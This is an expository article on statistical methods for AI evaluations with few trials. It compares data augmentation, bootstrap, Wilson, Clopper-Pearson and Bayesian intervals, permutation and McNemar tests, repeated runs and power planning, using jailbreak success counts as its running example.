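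The method requires the data holder to publish, along with the synthetic records, a small table of the sums of squares and cross-products of all the variables in the original data. From this table, an analyst can compute exactly the ordinary linear regression that the original data would have given. A linear model is wrong for a yes-or-no outcome, but its predictions contain information about how the outcome depends on the other variables. The analyst replaces the synthetic outcomes with these predictions and solves for the logistic coefficients. The generator therefore no longer has to learn how the outcome depends on the other variables, which was the hardest part of its task. The error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, provided that a remaining bias in the synthetic records disappears fast enough. Simulations make this assumption plausible but do not prove it.

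This helps researchers who cannot see confidential or otherwise unavailable original records, but not an evaluator with too few trials. The improvement comes from the original data, and an evaluator who has those data can fit the logistic regression to them directly.

Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, are more favourable to counting synthetic records as data. They write that pooling a generative model's output with the real records can increase the effective sample size if the model is correctly specified and accurately estimated, and that in ideal settings the gains may be substantial. This need not contradict the theorem that simulated trials add no information, because knowing the correct form of the model is a kind of outside knowledge, which the analyst could use by fitting that model to the real trials. They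 also warn that a wrong model biases the results, and that analysts who pool the data usually ignore the uncertainty that generation adds.

They consider a second approach more robust, in which the conclusion depends on the real data and the synthetic records only help with the analysis. For example, an analyst can try several versions of a test on synthetic records, choose the most sensitive one, and run it on the real data. If every version has a valid false positive rate, a poor generator will only lead to a less sensitive test. The analyst should fit the generator to separate data, such as a pilot run, because using the same outcomes to choose a test and then run it can itself produce false positives.

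### Filling up under-enrolled clinical trials

Medical researchers have proposed augmentation for a problem much like the evaluator's. Clinical trials often recruit too few patients, which can make their results inconclusive. El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, studied whether generated patients could make up the shortfall in cancer trials. As Kulynych and colleagues describe the method, researchers train a generative model on data from the patients already recruited, then analyze its synthetic patients alongside the real ones. El Kababji and colleagues evaluated the method by checking whether the augmented analyses replicated known results.

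Reproducing a significant result does not show that a method has added power, although replication has the appeal of using real patients and treatments instead of an invented disease. Suppose a completed trial found an effect three standard errors from zero (*z* = 3). An investigator keeps a random half of the patients in each arm and replaces the others with bootstrap draws from those who remain. The table gives large-sample approximations of how often the new analysis would again find a significant effect in the same direction. In the last row, the investigator enters every remaining patient twice, without simulating anything.

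| Analysis | Reproduces the significant result | False positive rate if the treatment has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining half alone | 59% | 5% |
| Remaining half plus as many simulated patients | 80% | 22% |
| Remaining half, every patient entered twice | 85% | 17% |

Augmentation appears to recover much of the lost power, but entering every patient twice appears to recover even more. Both procedures make it easier to declare an effect, whether or not there is one. Entering patients twice is equivalent to analysing the remaining half of the patients once with a *z* threshold of 1.39 instead of 1.96. A comparison of power is fair only between tests with the same false positive rate, so a replication study has to measure that rate as well.

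Agreement on the size of the effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining patients are part of the trial that serves as the benchmark. Half a trial will tend to agree with the whole even if both are wrong. In this example, the average squared distance from the half's estimate to the full trial's estimate is half that from the half's estimate to the true effect.

Kulynych and colleagues object that when a trial has actually failed to recruit enough patients, researchers cannot check the augmented estimate because they have no full trial to compare it with. They add that trial protocols specify in advance which patients the analysis will include, and that adding generated patients makes those rules meaningless.

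Investigators could measure false positives on real records by making the null hypothesis true. They would take a completed trial, shuffle the treatment labels so that treatment can no longer explain any difference, remove some patients, augment the rest and run the test. A valid method should find an effect in about 5% of repetitions. An evaluator could do the same with several hundred recorded trials of a single system by drawing two random groups of 20, treating them as systems A and B, and augmenting each. Any significant difference between the groups would be a false positive.

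### Training a predictor and testing a difference

The best evidence for augmentation comes from machine learning, where the purpose is to make a model predict better. Kulynych and colleagues describe work by Ktena and colleagues on medical image classifiers, which are often less accurate for patient groups with few examples in the training data. Ktena and colleagues trained an image generator on outside collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier would be used, and generated more examples for those groups. Classifiers trained on real and synthetic images together performed more evenly across groups and better at new hospitals. Betker and colleagues replaced the poor captions in an image generator's training data with detailed ones from a captioning model, and the generator then followed users' prompts more closely.

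Both successes used information from outside the original training set. Kulynych and colleagues report that when the generator learns only from that set, synthetic examples offer at most a modest benefit over much simpler methods, such as repeating the rare examples. They can help somewhat by reducing overfitting to a small dataset.

A predictor that does better on held-out data is useful however many independent observations went into it, whereas a p-value is wrong if the number of independent trials is wrong. Kulynych and colleagues note that a developer may have the hundreds of real cases needed to test a predictor but not the thousands needed to train it, and augmentation is reasonable to try in that situation. The test cases must come from the setting where the model will be used, since an improvement at one hospital may disappear at another.

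An evaluation can involve both uses. A team might train a classifier to judge whether responses are harmful, add synthetic responses to its training set, and confirm on a few hundred human-labelled responses that it now makes fewer mistakes. The team could then use the classifier to score 20 responses from each of two systems. Better scoring makes those 40 outcomes more accurate, but the test comparing the systems must still use 20 trials per system.

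## Simulation experiments on intervals and tests with fewer than 100 trials

The bootstrap, used as Efron intended, avoids the false precision of augmentation. But when trials are few, a 95% bootstrap interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. In simulation experiments on data like those from AI evaluations, intervals from simple formulas perform better than bootstrap intervals. Resampling does better at testing whether two systems differ.

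### Five settings with a known truth

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 success rates at random for each setting they studied. For every rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which makes 80,000 datasets per setting. They compared three main kinds of interval:

- The normal-theory interval is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve.
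- The bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the values from 10,000 resampled datasets.
- The Bayesian credible interval is the middle 95% of the posterior.

They added the Wilson interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval for single success rates.

| Setting | Example | Too narrow in small samples | Adequate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | Unrelated prompts | Normal-theory, bootstrap | Wilson, Bayesian, Clopper-Pearson (often too wide) |
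| Clustered outcomes | Several questions about one text | Every method except the Bayesian model with clusters | Bayesian model with clusters |
| Two systems, unpaired outcomes | Different prompts for each system | Normal-theory | Bayesian, intervals based on Fisher's test (often too wide) |
| Two systems, paired outcomes | The same prompts for both systems | Every non-Bayesian method | Bayesian |
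| A metric that is not an average | F1 score | Bootstrap | Bayesian |

The F1 score in the last row measures the performance of a classifier, such as an automated judge of harmful responses. It combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags.

Even with 100 independent questions, the normal-theory 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the interval can shrink to a single point, because its standard error is zero when the system succeeds on every question or on none. With 20 trials and one to three jailbreaks, its lower limit is negative. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

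The experiments favoured the Bayesian intervals by design because the true rates came from the same distribution as the prior. Under that condition, credible intervals have exactly the stated coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, while the analysis still assumed that all rates were equally plausible. For single success rates, the credible intervals became too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank as the sample size grew. In the clustered setting, the repeated experiments changed the success rates but not the assumed distribution of clustering strength, so they give an evaluator less assurance there.

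### Fixed rates and real benchmark data

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the methods at 12 fixed success rates between 2% and 98% rather than drawing the true rates from a prior. He ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of rate and sample size. He also drew small random subsets from the results of large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. The benchmark results came from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection and from six models that he ran on nine benchmarks.

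The table shows how often 95% intervals for a single success rate contained the true rate. BCa is a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness.

| Method | Synthetic, 15 trials | Synthetic, 30 trials | Synthetic, 100 trials | Synthetic, worst condition | Real, 15 trials | Real, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-theory | 69% | 80% | 91% | 17% | 85% | 95% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 91% | 17% | 86% | 95% |
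| BCa bootstrap | 68% | 79% | 93% | 17% | 83% | 96% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 91% | 96% | 96% |

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for large evaluations, recommends BCa and says it has better coverage than the ordinary bootstrap. On Arawjo's yes-or-no data, BCa's coverage was no better with 15 or 30 trials and only slightly better with 100.

The bootstrap's average coverage is so low on synthetic data because seven of the 12 rates lie within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 2%, 74% of datasets with 15 trials contain no successes, which makes the bootstrap interval 0% to 0%. Exact calculations for 20 trials show that the bootstrap and Wilson intervals both have 93% coverage at a true rate of 42%, but at 4% the bootstrap has only 55% coverage, compared with 96% for Wilson. The real benchmarks probably had fewer extreme rates, which would explain the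 smaller shortfall. But the bootstrap fails when an evaluator tests a system that rarely produces the harmful output, because the true rate is then close to 0%.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 trials. On his real data, the ordinary bootstrap had 94% coverage with 50 trials, so the advice is cautious for rates well away from the extremes. But evaluators don't know the true rate in advance, and the Wilson interval takes no more effort. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 trials.

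The bootstrap does better on graded outcomes. With 15 responses scored from 1 to 5, for example for harmfulness, its intervals had 92% coverage. A smoothed version reached 95%, but its intervals became slightly too wide as the sample grew.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, for yes-or-no outcomes, normal-theory and bootstrap intervals had too little coverage, while Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals were reliable. For metrics such as F1, which have no ready interval formula, it recommends a bootstrap with pseudo-counts, small amounts added to the observed counts so that none is zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated agents with three runs per task configuration and success rates that were mostly very high or very low. Normal-theory intervals had 25% coverage and Wilson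 intervals about 95%. A bootstrap that resampled only the runs had 17% coverage for the overall score, so the resampling must also draw whole items when trials repeat on the same items.

In *On Measuring Large Language Models Performance with Inferential Statistics*, Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025) report 100% coverage for a bootstrap that pools predictions from as few as three runs of a model. Existing methods reached at most 63%, even with eight runs. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bowyer and colleagues or Arawjo, who count the intervals that contain a known true rate, because Fraile-Hernández and Peñas measure the share of plausible scores from repeated runs that fall inside the interval. They also warn that small samples give unstable estimates, and recommend more than 300 to 1,000 examples for a reliable bootstrap distribution.

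### Three formulas for small samples

The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals need only the number of jailbreaks *k* and the number of trials *n*. System B in the running example had 4 jailbreaks in 20 trials.

The normal-theory interval computes its standard error from the observed rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is zero. Wilson's method instead asks of every possible true rate θ whether the observed rate lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that θ itself implies, √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*). The values of θ that pass form the interval. Solving for its two ends gives

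(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4).

For 4 in 20, the interval is 0.248 ± 0.168, or 8.1% to 41.6%. Its centre is close to the rate after adding two jailbreaks and two refusals to the record, because *z*²/2 is about 1.9.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every θ for which the observed count is not in the most extreme 2.5% of outcomes on either side. Let Q(*q*; *a*, *b*) be the point below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has probability *q*. A spreadsheet can compute it. The interval runs from

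Q(0.025; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) to Q(0.975; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*),

which is 5.7% to 43.7% for 4 in 20. Its coverage is never below 95%. In Arawjo's synthetic experiments it averaged 98%, so its guarantee comes at the price of a wider interval.

If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the Bayesian posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. The credible interval runs from

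Q(0.025; *k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) to Q(0.975; *k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1),

or 8.2% to 41.9%. This prior has the same effect as adding one jailbreak and one refusal to a record analysed with no prior information. Unlike the 180 simulated outcomes, these two do not depend on the data, and their number stays fixed while the real trials accumulate. They express an assumption that can be wrong. With a true rate of 2% and only 10 trials, a single jailbreak puts the lower limit at 2.3%, and the interval has just 82% coverage.

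| Method | 4 jailbreaks in 20 trials | 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-theory | 2.5% to 37.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 5% to 40% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 8.1% to 41.6% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.7% to 43.7% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 8.2% to 41.9% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

### No jailbreaks in 20 trials

The bootstrap performs worst when the trials contain no failures, which is the result a developer hopes for, because it then gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate.

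The Clopper-Pearson limit is easy to derive in this case. A system with a true rate of θ gives 20 refusals in a row with probability (1 − θ)²⁰. The upper limit is the θ for which this probability is 2.5%:

1 − 0.025^(1/20) = 16.8%.

An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers the limit to 13.9%. Either way, the 20 refusals are compatible with a system that produces the harmful output on one prompt in ten. Such a system would produce no harmful output in 12% of evaluations this size, and a system with a true rate of 5% would produce none in 36% of them.

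If the evaluator then draws 1,980 more outcomes from the observed rate and reports 0 jailbreaks in 2,000 trials, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/2000), or about 0.2%. The evaluator has made the limit about 90 times lower without running the system again. If the true rate were 5%, more than a third of evaluators who did this would report that it was below 0.2%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 368 real trials without a jailbreak.

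### Permutation tests

Permutation tests also generate artificial datasets, by reassigning the 40 outcomes to systems A and B. This is legitimate because, as in Fisher's exact test, every assignment is equally likely if the systems are equally vulnerable and the trials are independent. The test compares the observed gap between the systems with the gaps under other assignments.

1. Compute the observed gap between the attack success rates, which is 25 percentage points.
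2. Put the 13 jailbreaks and 27 refusals in one pile, shuffle them, deal 20 to each system and compute the new gap.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 25 points in either direction.

The 40 outcomes can be split into two groups of 20 in about 138 billion ways. Fisher's exact test, which gave the p-value of 0.18, counts them all. With 10,000 random shuffles, the estimated p-value has a Monte Carlo error of about 0.4 percentage points, and more shuffles bring it closer to Fisher's value.

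Each shuffled dataset contains the same 40 real outcomes, 20 per system, so *n* stays the same. The shuffles show how large a gap between the systems chance alone would produce at this sample size. Augmentation, by contrast, increases *n* with every simulated outcome.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Fisher's formula makes shuffling unnecessary. Permutation is more useful for graded scores or for statistics without a convenient formula. In Arawjo's experiments with paired continuous scores, a permutation test had a false positive rate of 4.8%, compared with 6.6% for a bootstrap test. If the evaluator ran several trials on each prompt, the shuffle would have to move all of a prompt's trials together.

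### Giving both systems the same prompts

In the running example, each system received its own 20 prompts. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce a jailbreak on any system, so part of the gap could be due to which prompts each system happened to receive. Running both systems on the same 20 prompts removes this source of noise and still takes only 40 trials.

McNemar's test compares two systems, A and B, that were given the same prompts. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one system produced the harmful output, since the others do not indicate which system is more vulnerable. If the systems are equally vulnerable, each of these prompts is as likely to have jailbroken A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability, if so, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

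Suppose all 4 prompts that jailbroke B also jailbroke A, and 5 others jailbroke only A. If each of those 5 had been equally likely to jailbreak only A or only B, all 5 would have jailbroken only A with probability 1/32. Doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives p = 0.063, compared with 0.18 for the same totals on separate prompts. The exact test is still conservative, because it cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with 5 or fewer disagreements. A common variant, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.031.

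The gain depends on how much the two systems' weaknesses overlap. In every row of the table, A has 9 jailbreaks and B has 4 on the same 20 prompts. The last column gives Bonett and Price's 2012 interval for the difference.

| Both jailbroken | Only A | Only B | Neither | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for A minus B, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 1 to 44 |
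| 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.070 | −2 to 48 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | −5 to 51 |

Pairing gains almost nothing when the overlap is two prompts, which is about what chance would produce. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, because switching to mid-p only after the exact test narrowly misses significance raises the false positive rate.

Testing both systems on the same prompts can increase power considerably. If the true jailbreak rates are 45% for system A and 20% for system B, Fisher's test on 20 separate prompts per system detects the difference about 29% of the time. With 20 shared prompts, the exact McNemar test detects it 38% of the time and the mid-p version 59%, provided every prompt that jailbreaks B also jailbreaks A. If 5% of prompts jailbreak only B, these detection rates fall to 32% and 45%. The gains over Fisher's test come from a better design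 and a less conservative test, and require no simulated outcomes.

The exact McNemar test is a permutation test in which a coin toss for each prompt decides whether to swap the outcomes of A and B. Swapping identical outcomes has no effect, so only prompts on which A and B disagree affect the result. In Arawjo's experiments on yes-or-no outcomes, the exact McNemar test and the permutation test had identical results, with an average false positive rate of 1.0% and power of 28%. The mid-p test had a false positive rate of 1.9% and power of 33%.

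Unlike the exact test, the mid-p test does not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. Its highest rate in any one condition was 7.7% on synthetic data and 8.7% on real data. Arawjo ran only 300 simulations per condition for these tests, so a few conditions would have shown rates this high by chance even if the true rate were 5%. He recommends mid-p for comparing two systems on the same yes-or-no items.

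### A disagreement about paired intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired differences. Their model has a success rate for each system and a correlation between the two systems' outcomes on the same question. They draw 10,000 combinations of these three quantities from the prior and weight each by how probable the observed data are under it.

Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which a calculator can produce. If *b* prompts jailbreak only A and *c* only B, let *d* = (*b* − *c*)/(*n* + 2) and *s* = (*b* + *c* + 2)/(*n* + 2). The interval is

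*d* ± 1.96 × √((*s* − *d*²)/(*n* + 2)).

It amounts to adding one disagreement in each direction before applying the normal-theory formula, so it doesn't collapse when there are no disagreements.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in worst condition | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian paired interval | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24% |
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20% |
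| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 26% |

These results, from Arawjo's synthetic yes-or-no data, include very lopsided comparisons, in which nearly all the disagreements favour one system. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over rates drawn from a prior, so such cases counted for little in their experiments. Evaluators who care about the worst case have some reason to prefer Bonett-Price, while the Bayesian interval's extra power may matter more to those who care about average performance. But the gap in worst-case coverage is under three points, and with 300 simulations each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the gap is weak evidence for either method. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items.

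In both experiments, bootstrap intervals had low coverage when there were few pairs. On synthetic data, coverage was 63% with 15 pairs, and no version of the bootstrap reached 95% even with 100. On real benchmark data, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rose from 83% with 15 pairs to 95% with 100.

### Comparing more than two systems

Comparing five systems in pairs takes ten tests. If each test had a 5% false positive rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. The usual remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. This reduces power, and it is stricter than necessary when all systems answer the same prompts, because their results are then correlated.

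Resampling can recover some of that power. The Romano-Wolf method takes the correlation into account by resampling all the systems' results together and recording the largest difference that chance produces in each resample. The number of items stays the same, as in a permutation test. Arawjo recommends the method for 30 items or more. With only 10 items from real benchmarks, its chance of at least one false positive was 7.8% instead of the intended 5%. For smaller samples, he recommends Shaffer's procedure, which adjusts the p-values from the separate tests by a formula. He also recommends Shaffer's procedure whenever any system's rarer outcome occurs fewer than five times, which would include system B with its 4 jailbreaks.

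## Repeated runs and the planning of new trials

The intervals and tests for small datasets mostly assume one run per prompt. An AI system often answers with some randomness, so an evaluator who runs the same prompt again may get a different outcome. Unlike a simulated trial, the second run is real data about the system. But it is not always a new independent unit, because a prompt that produced a jailbreak once is more likely than others to do so again.

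### How much a repeated run adds

Much of the standard advice on this for AI evaluations comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of questions, and he splits the variance of the score into two parts. In a jailbreak test, each prompt has its own probability of producing the harmful output. The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of these probabilities across prompts. The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average variance of the outcomes on a single prompt. With *K* items and *r* runs on each, the average has variance

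σ_b²/*K* + σ_w²/(*Kr*).

More runs shrink only the term with σ_w², while more prompts shrink both.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between items, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). If ρ is 0, all prompts have the same probability and a repeated run is as good as a new prompt. If ρ is 1, each prompt always gives the same outcome and a repeated run adds nothing. Rewriting the formula in terms of ρ shows that the variance is

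1 + (*r* − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all *Kr* trials were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 prompts 50 times each and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, so the 1,000 trials give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

| Runs per prompt | Total trials | Effective sample size |
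|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 200 | 31 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 33 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 33 |

The ceiling is *K*/ρ, here 20/0.6. Five runs per prompt already get most of the way there.

In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. A second run per question cuts the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. He warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce the noise. On true-or-false questions with this spread, a temperature of zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each question, so the between-item variance triples and repeated runs can no longer reduce the total variance.

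The design effect also applies to families of similar prompts. If the evaluator wrote the 20 prompts by rewording four templates, the template may be the independent unit. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent.

### New prompts or the same 20

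The ceiling of 33 applies to claims about prompts that the evaluator did not test. A developer may instead want to know whether an update changed the system's behaviour on a fixed list of 20 known problem prompts. The choice of prompts then adds no error, so the variance is only σ_w²/(*Kr*), which halves when the number of runs per prompt doubles. At an attack success rate of 45%, the 1,000 trials have a standard error of 1.0 percentage points for these 20 prompts and 8.7 points for untested prompts like them. The formula for 1,000 independent trials incorrectly gives 1.6 points in both cases.

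In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, computed across questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

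Keller and colleagues also analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. In the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, each system has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and together these determine the probability of success. The model assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve. When such a model fits well, it gives similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from the added assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check.

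Mixed models also estimate the two variances separately. In a NIST example, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies. The AI models answered each question more consistently on the table task, but their performance varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore improve precision more on the fallacies task.

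The table starts with 20 prompts run once each and compares three ways to add 180 outcomes, again with a rate of 45% and ρ = 0.6.

| Added outcomes | Effective sample size for new prompts | Standard error for new prompts | Standard error for the original 20 | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 11.1 points | 7.0 points | None |
| 180 new prompts, one run each | 200 | 3.5 points | 7.0 points | How the system responds to other prompts |
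| Nine more runs on each original prompt | 31 | 8.9 points | 2.2 points | How consistently it responds to the same prompt |
| 180 simulated trials | At most 20 | At least 11.1 points | At least 7.0 points | None about the system |

New prompts are usually more expensive than repeated runs, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the number of runs per item that minimises the variance for a fixed budget. In terms of ρ, it is

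*r* = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of an item / cost of a run).

If a new prompt costs the same as 25 runs and ρ is 0.6, the best choice is about four runs per prompt. If a new prompt costs nothing beyond the run itself, one run per prompt is best.

### Correlations measured on real systems

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two wordings of the instructions, for 15,840 runs in all. They excluded two models with inconsistent settings from their summary figures. For the other 14, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 under the more detailed wording, with a median of 0.74. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

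Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. These figures are for one benchmark at a fairly low temperature. A higher temperature or a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would probably lower ρ.

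Results may differ on other tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) studied 12,000 samples from a single creative exercise, thinking of uses for plastic bottles. It attributes between 11% and 34% of the total variance to differences among a model's answers to the same prompt, enough to make comparisons based on single answers unreliable.

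Repeated runs help more when two systems are compared on the same prompts than when one system is evaluated alone. Comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the between-item variance, but the run-to-run noise of both systems remains. Suppose system A's true rate is 45% and system B's is 35%, each with ρ = 0.6, and their probabilities on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.8. The intraclass correlation of the differences is then only 0.23. Repetition could cut the variance of the estimated gap by a factor of 4.3, compared with 1.7 for a single system's rate.

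Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that run-to-run noise in paired comparisons was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant with one run and no pairing. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

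The gain from repeated runs varies between comparisons. In July 2026, the job-search company Indeed published measurements of how much step-by-step reasoning changed the accuracy of five small models on mathematics and biology questions. The ρ of the differences ranged from about 0 to 0.89. At the top of that range, reasoning raised one model's mathematics score by 42 points, and five runs per question narrowed the interval by only 3%. For a model whose score changed by one point, ρ was 0.02 and five runs narrowed the interval by more than half.

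Adding runs or prompts will not average out the effect of a choice that applies to every trial. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the model, the temperature and the scoring method as such choices. Averaging their effects requires running the evaluation under several alternatives.

### Resampling whole items

A bootstrap can account for repeated runs if it draws whole items. For the 20 prompts with 50 runs each, the evaluator draws 20 prompts with replacement, includes all 50 outcomes of a prompt each time it is drawn, and computes the attack success rate.

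Indeed compared this scheme with four others in a simulation with a known accuracy of 70%. The table shows the results for 200 inputs, from 2,000 simulated datasets per scheme.

| Scheme | Runs per input | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw inputs that have one run each | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Draw inputs and keep all their runs | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Draw inputs and keep one random run of each | 5 | 100% | 12.7 points |
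| Draw inputs, then redraw the runs within each | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Replace each input's runs with their most common answer | 5 | 0% | 8.9 points |

When an estimate averages five runs per input, keeping one random run gives an interval suited to a single-run estimate. Redrawing the runs within each input counts some of the run-to-run noise twice, because the differences between the inputs' averages already include it. Taking the most common answer estimates a different quantity. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time on every two-option question, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

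In Indeed's simulation, the correlation between repeated runs (ρ) was only 0.025, which makes repeated runs almost as good as new inputs and exaggerates the differences between schemes. Zhou and colleagues simulated 99 problems with ρ between 0.59 and 0.96. Redrawing the runs gave coverage of 95% to 96%, and keeping them all gave 93.5% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues prefer to redraw the runs, while Indeed prefers to keep them, but the choice hardly matters when the correlation is that high.

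Drawing whole items fails when there are only three or four of them. Three prompts can be drawn with replacement in 27 equally likely ways. One way gives the lowest-rate prompt three times, and another gives the highest-rate prompt three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest prompt's rate to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three prompts fall on the same side of it. If each prompt is equally likely to fall on either side, this happens a quarter of the time, so the 95% interval has 75% coverage. With four prompts, coverage is below 87.5%. More runs per prompt or more bootstrap samples do not help.

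With so few prompts, it is better to average the runs on each one and use the *t*-distribution, which allows for a poorly estimated variance. Suppose three prompts have rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. The bootstrap interval is 20% to 80%, but the *t* interval is 50% plus or minus 75 percentage points, which includes every possible rate. Three prompts that differ so much give almost no information about the average over all prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few clusters. An evaluator who can write more prompts should do that instead.

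### Simulating an experiment before running it

Suppose an evaluator is planning new trials to compare systems A and B on the same prompts, and a difference of 10 points would affect the decision about which one to deploy. A simulation to choose the number of trials has six steps.

1. Assume true rates that differ by 10 points, such as 45% and 35%. Also assume how much the prompts vary and how closely the two systems' weaknesses overlap.
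2. Choose a number of prompts and runs. For each simulated prompt, draw a jailbreak probability for A and one for B, then use them to generate the outcomes.
3. Apply the test planned for the real data, and note whether p is below 0.05.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The share of simulated experiments that detect the difference is the power.
5. Increase the number of prompts until the power reaches the target, often 80%.
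6. Set the true difference to zero and repeat, to check that the test's false positive rate is about 5%.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. None of the simulated outcomes goes into the final analysis.

For simple designs, Miller gives a formula that approximates the result. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of prompts is

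*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/*r* + σ_B²/*r*) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two systems' probabilities, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-item variances. With the correlations assumed earlier (0.6 within prompts and 0.8 between the systems), detecting a 10-point difference requires the following.

| Design | Prompts | Total runs, both systems |
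|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each system, one run each | about 750 | about 750 |
| Same prompts, one run per system | about 195 | about 390 |
| Same prompts, five runs per system | about 75 | about 750 |
| Same prompts, unlimited runs | about 45 | Unlimited |

Repeated runs reduce the number of prompts a trial needs but increase the total number of runs. The best design again depends on how much a new prompt costs.

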